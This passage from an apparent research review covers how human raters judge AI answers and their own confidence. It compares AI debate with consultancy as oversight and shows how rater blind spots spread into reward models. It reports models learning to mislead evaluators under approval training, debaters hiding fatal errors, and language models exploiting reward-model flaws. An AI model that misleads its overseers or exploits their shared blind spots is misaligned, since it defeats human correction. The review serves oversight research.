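Better estimates did not lead to better answers, though. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right on 39% of the same questions. A layperson can learn from an honest warning that an answer is doubtful, but still lack the knowledge to correct it. The warning would be more useful to someone who could pass the question to a specialist.

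Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models write overly convincing explanations partly because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training models on human approval made evaluators err more often and more confidently.

### Estimating one's own score with AI

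In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States had to consult the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at least once on each problem. On average, they solved 13.0 problems but thought they had solved 16.5. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7.

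A comparison with older data on people who worked without AI seemed to show that using AI makes people overestimate themselves. The second experiment is a better test because it included its own group without AI. The researchers also promised people a small payment for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With GPT-4o (245 people) | Without AI (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
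| Mean estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mean confidence when right | 86 | 78 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| AUROC2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People with GPT-4o scored 3.6 points higher than those without it and estimated their scores 3.5 points higher. Both groups overestimated their scores by almost four points. Using AI didn't change how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones, but it made them more confident in individual answers, including wrong ones, where confidence was about ten points higher. The confidence scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so we can't compare confidence ratings directly with accuracy.

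People who said they understood the technical side of AI overestimated their scores more, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2 in both experiments). Technical knowledge may make people trust AI too much, or people who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their scores. The researchers didn't test anyone's knowledge of AI, so they can't tell which explanation is right. They also report that the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared among people using AI, although the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves the most.

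Many participants hardly evaluated the AI's answers. About three-quarters of the 11,944 messages in the first experiment were copies of the problems, and 59% of participants described relying heavily on GPT-4o's replies. On average, participants thought GPT-4o alone would have solved about 18 of the 20 problems. Some impossible answers above 20 slightly inflate that average, but it suggests that people overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated the model's.

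Estimating one's score on a test taken with AI help is different from grading the AI's answers. If GPT-4o gets a problem wrong, a test-taker who spots the error still loses the point unless they can find the right answer, while a rater only needs to spot the error. An estimate of 17 out of 20 may therefore reflect trust in the model, in one's own reasoning or both, and it doesn't show whether the person could have said which of the model's answers were wrong.

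For a rater who accepts every answer, estimating the AI's accuracy is the same as estimating the accuracy of their own verdicts. If a rater marks all 20 of GPT-4o's answers as correct and believes that about 18 are, when about 14 are, they overestimate the number of their own correct verdicts by about four.

### Deference depends on how the source looks

People don't defer to something just because it comes from AI. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 laypeople in the United States to rate the logic of comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that something must be right because it is traditional. People wrote all the comments with AI assistance, but the researchers varied what they told participants about the author.

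| Label on the comment | Mean rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Comments without a fallacy averaged about 3.8 whatever the label. For comments with a fallacy, the "AI" label made little difference compared with no label, while the two labels that put a human first made people much more lenient. People were about as confident under those two labels as under the others, even though they accepted more bad arguments.

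Spotting a fallacy takes no specialist knowledge, so these participants did not need to rely on the author. Recchia and colleagues' participants may have deferred to the AI because they were judging questions of law and surgery and had heard that it was usually right.

An experiment without AI answers supports the idea that a reputation for expertise affects confidence. Chen, Ren and Guo (2026), in *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment*, had people revise English–Chinese translations supposedly by an expert, a peer or an unnamed translator. When people believed an expert had translated the text, they were more overconfident about faulty passages and more likely to leave the errors in. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people trusted a translation less, and changed it more, when they thought it came from AI. Raters may therefore trust an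 AI system too much in fields where they regard it as an expert and too little in others.

### What these studies say about neighbouring experts

None of these studies was designed to compare specialists, neighbouring experts and laypeople on the same AI answers. For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues planned to recruit people without professional experience in medicine or law, but too many dropped out of an initial test. They then accepted people of any background, a few of whom may have been specialists or neighbouring experts.

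Of the 116 participants in the second experiment, including the ten who saw no AI answers, 16 had worked or studied in medicine and 10 in law. Neither kind of experience had a detectable effect on how much probability people gave to the right answers. This was a weak test because the analysis looked for an effect across all the questions together. Three of the four subjects were unrelated to medicine, so even a large advantage on the surgery questions for participants with medical experience could have gone unnoticed.

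Steyvers and colleagues asked people how well they thought they would do on each of the multiple-choice subjects. When judging GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to get more than half the questions right scored 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, and everyone else scored 0.58. The difference was not reliable. Feeling knowledgeable about a subject didn't help people judge AI answers in it, just as feeling familiar with a topic hadn't helped the journal editors. Both results concern how much people felt they knew, so they don't show how actual knowledge would affect their judgments.

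The participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments were members of the public. Those with the most relevant experience had taken the law-school test before (13 people in the first experiment and 51 in the second), and they did about as well as everyone else.

Recchia and colleagues say that the strong confirmation bias they found may not extend to expert judges, who find the answers easier to evaluate. That is plausible for specialists but less clear for experts in neighbouring fields, who can check more of an answer than a layperson can but may also find more that seems to support it. Suppose the molecular biologist spends 20 minutes researching the answer about methotrexate. They will find the error if they look up the dose, but if they look up the enzyme instead, because that is the part they know how to research, they will find many sources that agree with the answer. They may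 then become surer of the whole answer without learning anything about the dose.

All the AI answers in these experiments came from models that are two to four years old and much weaker than current ones. A better model can make raters look better calibrated without any improvement in their judgment. Suppose a model is right on 98 of 100 answers, and a rater approves all 100 with 95% confidence. The rater is only three points underconfident but has missed both errors, and because every answer got the same confidence, the ratings wouldn't help a specialist find them.

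## Raters' confidence when AI systems argue before them

The freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching each of GPT-4's answers had to find its mistakes themselves. In a debate, a second AI system helps look for them. Two advisers argue for opposite answers before the rater, called the judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the judge should be "calibrated enough to be able to avoid costly mistakes". Several studies have therefore measured judges' confidence as well as their accuracy, and compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one adviser.

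### How debate and consultancy work

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read, while the debaters had the full text. Later studies adapted this design.

1. The judge sees a question with one right and one wrong answer, and gives a probability for each.
2. Each debater gets one of the answers at random. Both write an opening statement without seeing the other's.
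3. The judge comments or asks questions and updates the probabilities, and then each debater replies. A speech can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge knows that the debater didn't invent them.
4. The judge asks for another round or ends the debate. The last probabilities are the verdict.

The judge's score was

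$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where p is the final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. This rule rewards honest probabilities. Leaving aside the cost of extra rounds, a judge who is right 80% of the time averages −0.72 by reporting 80%, but −1.34 by reporting 99%, because the rare confident mistakes cost so much.

Consultancy follows the same steps with a single consultant, who may write twice as much per round. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of training on human approval. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is also in a consultancy, though a good model is wrong far less than half the time.

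### What an opponent could do for a judge's confidence

Suppose a consultant defends the daily methotrexate tablet to the molecular biologist and correctly explains the enzyme the drug inhibits. The biologist will find the error only if they think to ask how often patients take the drug. In a debate, the opponent can quote the prescribing information, which specifies a weekly dose. The biologist then reaches the right verdict and learns that the correct biochemistry was a poor reason to trust the dose.

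An opponent who looks for faults and finds none can also give the judge good reason to be more confident. A weak search should barely raise a biologist's confidence. But if the biologist is 75% sure of an answer, and an opponent who would expose 90% of wrong answers finds no serious fault, the biologist's confidence should rise to about 97%.

Debate works only if the opponent can find the fault and the judge can recognise it. Debaters have to attack the other side even when it is right, so the judge always hears objections and must work out which ones are fatal. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update* describes tests in which dishonest human debaters could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Participants tested by Recchia and colleagues were not clearly more accurate when they just read arguments for both answers, so the exchange itself may also matter.

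### Judges who could not read the story

Michael and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023 with human debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, and with GPT-4.

| Advisers | Sessions | Judge right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| One human consultant | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Two GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| One GPT-4 consultant | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

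Judges were best calibrated in the human debates. There were fewer consultancies, which slightly inflates their measured calibration error, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap between consultancies and debates. When judges were less than 90% confident, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies.

Judges were overconfident in all four settings when they reported 90% to 100% confidence. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident in a verdict were right only 88% of the time. The answer key accounts for some of this overconfidence. Debaters' feedback suggested that some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked correct, and the researchers estimated that even an ideal judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time.

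The judges' mistakes help explain why consultancy misled them. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant who was arguing for the wrong answer. In 25% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers, which may be why debate didn't help when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

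A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo draft each argument 16 times and kept the most persuasive draft. Twenty-one judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions about similar stories, and were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies.

Judges were also better calibrated in debates, where they were underconfident. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and were right on 94% of those. Underconfidence is expected given the hard–easy effect and a confidence scale that stopped at 95%.

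Accuracy and Brier scores varied less from judge to judge in debates than in consultancies. The difference arose because some judges were much better than others at handling consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Each judge faced only about a dozen of these consultants, so luck must explain some of the spread. If the rest reflects real differences between judges, the choice of judge matters less in debates than in consultancies.

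Neither study shows that debate made judges better at telling whether their own verdicts were correct. Debate made them right more often, and higher accuracy by itself tends to reduce overconfidence.

### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

In both story experiments, judges started with almost no opinion about the answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers a subject on which people had firm views, COVID-19. Half of the 68 Americans recruited accepted mainstream views of it, and the other half believed that people had made the virus and that vaccines and masks don't work.

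The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then had three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, whom they could question, and gave a new verdict and confidence rating. The debaters and consultants could cite web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side. There were 448 debates and 448 consultations.

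| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Judges began with Brier scores slightly worse than 0.25, the score they would get by reporting 50% every time. Debate improved their scores to slightly better than 0.25, while consultancy made them much worse.

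Splitting the Brier score, as in the worked example with raters A, B and C, shows how much of each change came from accuracy. In debates, the part that depends only on accuracy fell by 0.023, more than half of the total improvement of 0.041. In consultancies, that part rose by only 0.003, while the whole score rose by 0.069. The worse score in consultancies therefore came almost entirely from judges' confidence, which became a much worse guide to whether they were right.

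Judges were still overconfident after both consultancies and debates, most of all when they reported more than 80% confidence. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after a session, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancies and 10 in debates. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the consultant argued against it.

The benefit was clearest for judges with mainstream views. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 71% in debates and fell from 63% to 56% in consultancies. Sceptical judges improved in both, from 62% to 69% in debates and from 59% to 64% in consultancies. For these judges, the difference between the two protocols was not reliable.

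The comparison has a serious weakness because the researchers did not assign judges to the protocols at random. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Accuracy and Brier scores before the sessions were similar, so the chosen judges probably didn't know more about COVID-19. But they had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments.

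The confidence scale is another problem, because some judges reported less than 50% confidence in a true-or-false verdict instead of switching to the other one. They may have been rating how strongly they felt, in which case the Brier scores understate how well they could judge their own accuracy. This affects both protocols, so it matters less for the comparison between them.

### Later debates without a hidden text

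Much of the research since the story experiments has used AI judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, examines whether debate helps a weaker model supply better training signals for a stronger one. Studies with AI judges have had mixed results when the debaters have no hidden text to quote from. These studies also can't measure how well people know their own limits.

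Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without using a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technical developments, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, then either read a debate about them or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

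Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure was below chance partly because about half the participants held a false general belief that made the wrong statement look right, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Debate clearly corrected some of these errors, but only about 90 people judged these debates on their own, so 57.6% is not reliably better than chance. Consultancy made people more confident but did not reliably change their accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

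Verdicts given with high confidence were right more often. When Carro and colleagues added participants who read a debate before discussing it in a group, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 75.0%, for verdicts with a confidence of at least 85. Judges were not asked to give their confidence as a probability, so these figures can't show whether they were too sure.

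*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University, reports less encouraging results. In debates about detective stories, designed to test judges' biases, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and those most familiar with the genre did worse than those least familiar with it. The 369 judges were right only about half the time overall, so there was little accuracy for their confidence to reflect.

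Judges who called themselves very familiar with detective stories and puzzles were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported low familiarity. This result is exploratory. The researchers examined four kinds of self-reported experience, and this difference only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could easily have arisen by chance. At most, it is a reason to test whether feeling familiar with a subject makes people worse at judging debates about it.

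### Missing a text and missing the training

The judges in the story experiments lacked information but had the skills they needed. Once a debater quoted the decisive passage, the judge could understand it as well as anyone. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. In a test with an AI judge, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the quotations.

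Sometimes a neighbouring expert lacks only a fact that the specialist knows. The biologist, for example, doesn't know that arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, but would understand it if told. By stating the fact, an opposing AI system could improve both the judge's verdict and the judge's confidence in it.

Now suppose the debaters disagree about whether a trial's results apply to a patient with failing kidneys who takes six other medicines. Both quote genuine papers. One argues that the patient differs from those in the trial in a way that makes the dose dangerous, and the other replies that the difference is too small to matter. The biologist understands every sentence, and the first debater has pointed out a difference the biologist would have missed. But the biologist has never treated such a patient and can't tell whether the difference makes the dose dangerous.

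A well-calibrated judge would report something close to 50% at that point and let a pharmacist decide. The experiments give little evidence about whether experts in neighbouring fields would do this. Rahman and colleagues' study came closest to a specialist field, but its judges were laypeople chosen for their beliefs. Carro and colleagues also recruited non-experts, and their questions mostly depended on a single fact, such as whether a supercomputer had reached a certain speed. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them.

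Experts in neighbouring fields might be more confident than laypeople judging the same debate, because they can follow more of the argument. That confidence would be useful if they also knew which points were decisive. A biologist who judges the debate on its biochemistry, where both sides may be right, could be very sure who won for reasons unrelated to the decisive point, the dose.

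## What raters' misjudgment of themselves does to an oversight system

The harm done by a rater's confident mistake depends on how the oversight system handles it. Raters may be able to choose their tasks, skip a question or pass it to a specialist. Developers may give confident votes more weight, and may train a reward model on the results. All of these steps rely on raters knowing their own limits, but some are undermined mostly by metacognitive bias, a general tendency to report high or low confidence. Others are undermined mostly by poor metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that raters can't tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones.

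### Choosing tasks and abstaining

Google used to tell contract raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Engadget. A rule like this makes raters compare their knowledge with a fixed standard, so most of the harm comes from bias in how they judge their own knowledge. Suppose two molecular biologists know equally little about dosing, but one believes they have critical expertise in it and the other doesn't. The first accepts every dosing task and the second skips them all, so the person who overrates their knowledge ends up judging the dosing answers.

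The newer guidelines told raters to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the area. A Google spokesperson told Engadget that this shouldn't necessarily affect accuracy, since a rater without the expertise can still comment on formatting, for example. One contractor objected that skipping a task was meant to improve accuracy by "giving it to someone better". The newer rule also requires raters to have some sense of which parts they understand. A biologist who thinks a daily methotrexate tablet looks normal has no reason to add a note.

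Some raters know their limits but can't act on them. In the Guardian article that casilli.fr reprinted, a rater said he was told to check the accuracy of answers to questions on astrophysics and mathematics about which he had "no knowledge".

Whether raters abstain also depends on how abstaining is scored. Suppose a rater earns one point for a right verdict, none for a wrong one and r points for abstaining. The rater does best by abstaining whenever their confidence is below r. If r is 0.6, rater B from the worked example abstains on the verdicts given with 50% confidence. Raters A and C never report less than 70%, so they never abstain. If r is zero, abstaining never improves a rater's expected score, however unsure they are. Bias therefore affects how often raters abstain, and sensitivity determines whether they abstain on the questions they are likely to get wrong.

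Jain and colleagues could have measured this sensitivity. Their raters reported confidence in each verdict on a four-point scale, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", but the researchers didn't use these reports in their analysis.

### Escalation

Suppose A, B and C each give 1,000 verdicts, of which 300 are wrong. As before, A always reports 70% confidence, B reports 90% or 50%, and C reports 100% or 80%. A fourth rater, D, reports 90% on half the verdicts and 50% on the rest, as B does, but only 60% of the verdicts D gives at 90% are right. Suppose also that the specialists who receive escalated verdicts are always right.

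| Rater | Errors left after escalating the 500 least confident | Number escalated if the rule is "below 75%" | Errors left under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 300 |
| D | 200 | 500 | 200 |

When specialists check the 500 least confident verdicts, only sensitivity matters. B's 500 include 250 of the 300 mistakes, so 50 remain. A is equally confident in every verdict, so the company has to choose 500 at random, and 150 mistakes remain.

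D does worse than random choice, with 200 mistakes left and an AUROC2 of 0.38. A check for overall overconfidence would not reveal the problem, because D's mean confidence of 70% matches D's accuracy. A biologist could resemble D on a set of answers in which the best biochemistry often came with the worst dosing advice. A company that knew about the problem could escalate D's confident half instead and leave only 100 mistakes, but it would need an answer key to discover the problem.

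Bias matters once the company sets a fixed cut-off. C ranks verdicts as well as B does, but never reports confidence below 80%, so no verdict reaches a specialist and all 300 mistakes remain. A's verdicts all fall below the cut-off, so the specialists redo all of A's work and remove every mistake.

Ranking verdicts by confidence avoids this problem only within one rater's work. Suppose the company pools A's and C's 2,000 verdicts and can have specialists check only 1,000. The 1,000 least confident verdicts are all A's, so the specialists correct A's mistakes and leave all 300 of C's. If they had checked 500 from each rater, 200 mistakes would have remained.

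Evidence on how well people delegate work is mixed. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) analysed 149 people's decisions about whether to delegate a logic task. Those who expected to make more errors delegated more often, and their expectations tracked their actual errors. But they were deciding whether to delegate a whole task, so this doesn't show that they knew which of their answers were wrong. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises less encouraging research by Fügener and colleagues, in which people misjudged what they knew and delegated poorly to AI, while AI delegated efficiently to people.

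### Dividing the work by the AI's confidence

Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident, instead of asking them to decide which sentences they should check. They then tested whether the same AI could help people with those sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were.

The researchers compared ten groups, averaging 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's work, such as its search results, quotes from web pages, reasoning, verdict or confidence. One group saw two write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows individual accuracy for three groups.

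| What people saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) |

Search results and quotes were the only kind of help that reliably improved accuracy. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided people when it was wrong. They often didn't know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. Showing them the AI's confidence didn't prevent this, even though that confidence was low for all these sentences. The opposing write-ups did no harm when the AI was wrong, but didn't help when it was right.

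In a further experiment, people who saw search results and quotes judged 84.5% of the 280 sentences correctly by majority vote. Combining their verdicts with the AI's on the remaining sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, up from 89.3% when people worked unaided. Practice may explain part of the gain, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then, search results and quotes no longer helped raters, and seeing all of the AI's output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. The help that works best for laypeople may therefore be wrong for specialists, though the study didn't compare the two groups.

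### Weighting votes by confidence

When several raters judge the same answer, a company can count their votes equally or give more weight to confident ones. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020), in *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting*, describe the best rule for raters who form their verdicts independently and report accurate probabilities. Nitzan and Paroush published it in 1982. A vote given with confidence c has the weight

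$$w = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

which is the logarithm of the odds that the verdict is right. The company adds the weights of the votes for "correct" and subtracts those for "incorrect". If the total S is positive, the group's verdict is "correct", and the group's confidence in its verdict is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-|S|}}$$

Meyen and colleagues give the example of three students judging a criminal suspect. One is 76% sure that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure of guilt. A simple majority would convict. Under the weighted rule, the first vote has a weight of 1.15 and the others 0.04 each, so the group finds the suspect innocent with 75% confidence.

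Bias can do serious damage because the rule uses reported confidence without correcting it. When C reports 80% confidence, C is right only half the time, so the vote should have zero weight, but it gets 1.39. When C reports 100%, the weight is infinite and C overrules everyone else, although one in ten of those verdicts is wrong. If all raters exaggerated so that every weight doubled, the same side would still win, and only the group's confidence would be too high. Bias changes the verdict when it differs between raters. Poor sensitivity does less harm, because A's votes all get the same weight of 0.85 and simply don't benefit from the rule.

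Groups that talk can approximate the rule. Meyen and colleagues had 21 students work in threes to decide whether a fair or a biased coin had produced sequences of coloured disks. After discussion, the groups were as accurate as the rule, though they weighted votes somewhat more equally. The task suited them, because each student saw a different sequence and people tend to be well calibrated on such judgments. Discussion can also give extra weight to a confident manner. In the Guardian article, a GlobalLogic worker described meetings to settle disagreements between raters, in which "the more domineering of the two" bullied the other into changing their answers.

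Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, shows how powerful the rule is when votes are independent. (This is a different Li from the one who studied grant reviewers.) If rater k is right with probability p_k, the answers are equally likely to be correct or incorrect, and the weights use the true accuracies, then

$$P(\text{group wrong}) \le \frac{1}{2}\prod_{k} 2\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$$

With 100 raters who are each right only 60% of the time, the group would be wrong at most 6.5% of the time. Even a rater who is right 30% of the time helps as much as one who is right 70% of the time, because a negative weight makes their vote count for the other side. But a rater who reports confidence on a scale from 50% to 100% can never receive a negative weight from that report, so a company would need an answer key to discover that the rater is usually wrong.

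### When raters share a blind spot

The rule fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose five molecular biologists each approve the methotrexate answer with 80% confidence, and a pharmacist rejects it with 95% confidence. The biologists' weights add up to 6.93 and the pharmacist's weight is 2.94, so the group approves a potentially fatal dose with 98% confidence.

All five biologists approved the answer because the biochemistry is right and the schedule looks ordinary, so their votes are close to a single piece of evidence. Counting them as one vote gives 1.39 against 2.94, and the group rejects the answer with 83% confidence. Even if each biologist is well calibrated, and is right on 80% of the answers they approve with 80% confidence, the group can still be badly wrong because the rule counts the same evidence five times.

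A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here k is the number of raters, and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. If that correlation were 0.5, five biologists would count as 1.7 independent votes, and adding more biologists would never raise the total above two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the models had erred independently. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, which would be extremely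 rare if their errors were independent. Across four sets of questions, stable methods of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten AI judges, which were worth about 3.5 independent votes even when they all agreed.

Panels of people did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but that estimate is probably too high for raters in a specialist field. Kohli's answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people, so any mistake that most of them shared counted as the right answer. The people also didn't come from one profession, and biologists who learned from the same textbooks could share more errors about dosing than a mixed group would.

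A company can't detect errors that all its raters share by looking for disagreement among them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for judges who give numerical scores. Suppose every biologist scores an answer two points too high. Their scores will be the same as if the answer were two points better and they had judged it correctly. Only outside evidence, such as a pharmacist's verdict, can distinguish the two cases.

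### What a reward model learns from raters' mistakes

When developers train a reward model on raters' verdicts, the pattern of mistakes can matter more than their number.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, of which 900 differ in their biochemistry and 100 differ in whether they recommend a safe weekly dose or a dangerous daily one. If raters err at random on 10% of each kind, they still prefer the weekly dose in 90 of the 100 dosing pairs, and the reward model can learn to score it higher. Now suppose they judge all the biochemistry correctly but prefer the daily dose every time. They are still right on 90% of the pairs, but the reward model learns to score the dangerous dose higher, and a language model trained on its scores will recommend that dose more often. Collecting more verdicts from the same raters would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

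Confident mistakes are especially harmful because the earlier steps don't remove them. Raters can skip or escalate a question they feel unsure about, and a weighted vote gives an unsure verdict little influence. After specialists have checked B's least confident half, 50 mistakes remain, and B is 90% confident in each of them. B's sensitivity determines how many mistakes remain, but not whether they are related. If they are unrelated slips, the reward model may learn little from them. If all 50 approve the same kind of dosing error, it may learn the error.

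Optimisation then seeks out the answers that the shared mistake favours. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple case in which a system generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Under their assumptions about the errors,

$$\text{expected loss of quality} \le 2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The loss is measured against the best of the K answers, and v describes the size of the errors that remain after averaging. Increasing K from 10 to 1,000 raises the upper limit on the loss by 73%, but the actual loss may be much smaller.

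Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which mistakes spread during training. They used AI judges to train two small language models to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". When a judge wrongly approved a single answer, the model mostly memorised it for that question. On the training questions, judges approved wrong answers from the models they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

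A judge's doubts about a whole kind of question affect the model's answers much more widely. The 750 training questions included 12 about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire, that one of the models had answered correctly. One judge rejected 11 of these answers, and after training, the model refused to answer 98% of new questions about former capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts on those 12 questions in another training set, the share of refusals rose from 5% to 90%.

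The judge gave correct answers high probabilities, such as 96% for Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the researchers had set it to accept only answers it scored above 98%. It therefore rejected answers it only mildly doubted, and training on these rejections taught the model to refuse questions about former capitals in general, including most of those whose answers the judge would have accepted. Taking the majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they shared the same doubts. The damage was also hard to notice, since the model's accuracy and overall refusal rate were much the same as after training with equally strict but random rejections.

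Random mistakes sometimes did harm. In one set of questions, the answer key marked over a third of the right answers as wrong, and these errors were spread across many subjects. One model trained on this set refused 70% of new questions and scored lower than it had before training.

These experiments used short answers and no human raters. The blind spot also made judges reject right answers, whereas the biologists approve a wrong one. Wrongly approving a pattern may be worse. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic false rejections tended to delay learning, while exploitable false approvals could stall a model's progress or make its performance collapse. Yue and Vance also found that in all eight runs, judges rewarding long answers taught models to write long answers to new questions. A model could likewise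 repeat a daily dosing schedule for many drugs, though nobody has tested this.

Correcting the mistakes after they are found may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on examples of the flaws a language model had exploited. In the next round of training, the language model's scores from the reward model kept rising, while a separate measure of quality rose at first and then fell. Most of the flaws the language model exploited in that round were new.

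If Bowkis and colleagues are right, the mistakes that remain after a model is trained are also mostly the ones raters are least likely to catch. A company that measured B's sensitivity before that training could therefore overestimate how many of the new model's errors B will pass to a specialist.

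## How raters' self-knowledge can be improved or replaced

A company whose raters misjudge themselves can try to improve their confidence reports or organise the work to rely less on them. Feedback and training often reduce overconfidence, but there is much less evidence that they improve metacognitive sensitivity.

### Learning from results

Weather forecasters are the usual example of people with well-founded confidence. A book quoted in The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* describes a study in which it rained almost 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain. When doctors in another study gave a 90% chance that a patient had pneumonia, only about 15% of the patients had it. The article attributes the difference partly to feedback, which forecasters get the next day but doctors rarely get after a diagnosis.

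The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from feedback, because doctors who fear missing a case also have a reason to give a high estimate. The Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds* reports a later survey of more than 550 clinicians, who also overestimated how likely patients were to have pneumonia and other diseases.

Tournament chess players get excellent feedback on their skill because their results continually update their public Elo ratings. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players with an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. On average, players thought their true ability was 89 points above their rating. A player who believes this expects to take about 62% of the points against an equally rated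 opponent. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed to deserve. The top-rated players were well calibrated and the low-rated ones overestimated themselves most, though regression to the mean would produce some of that pattern.

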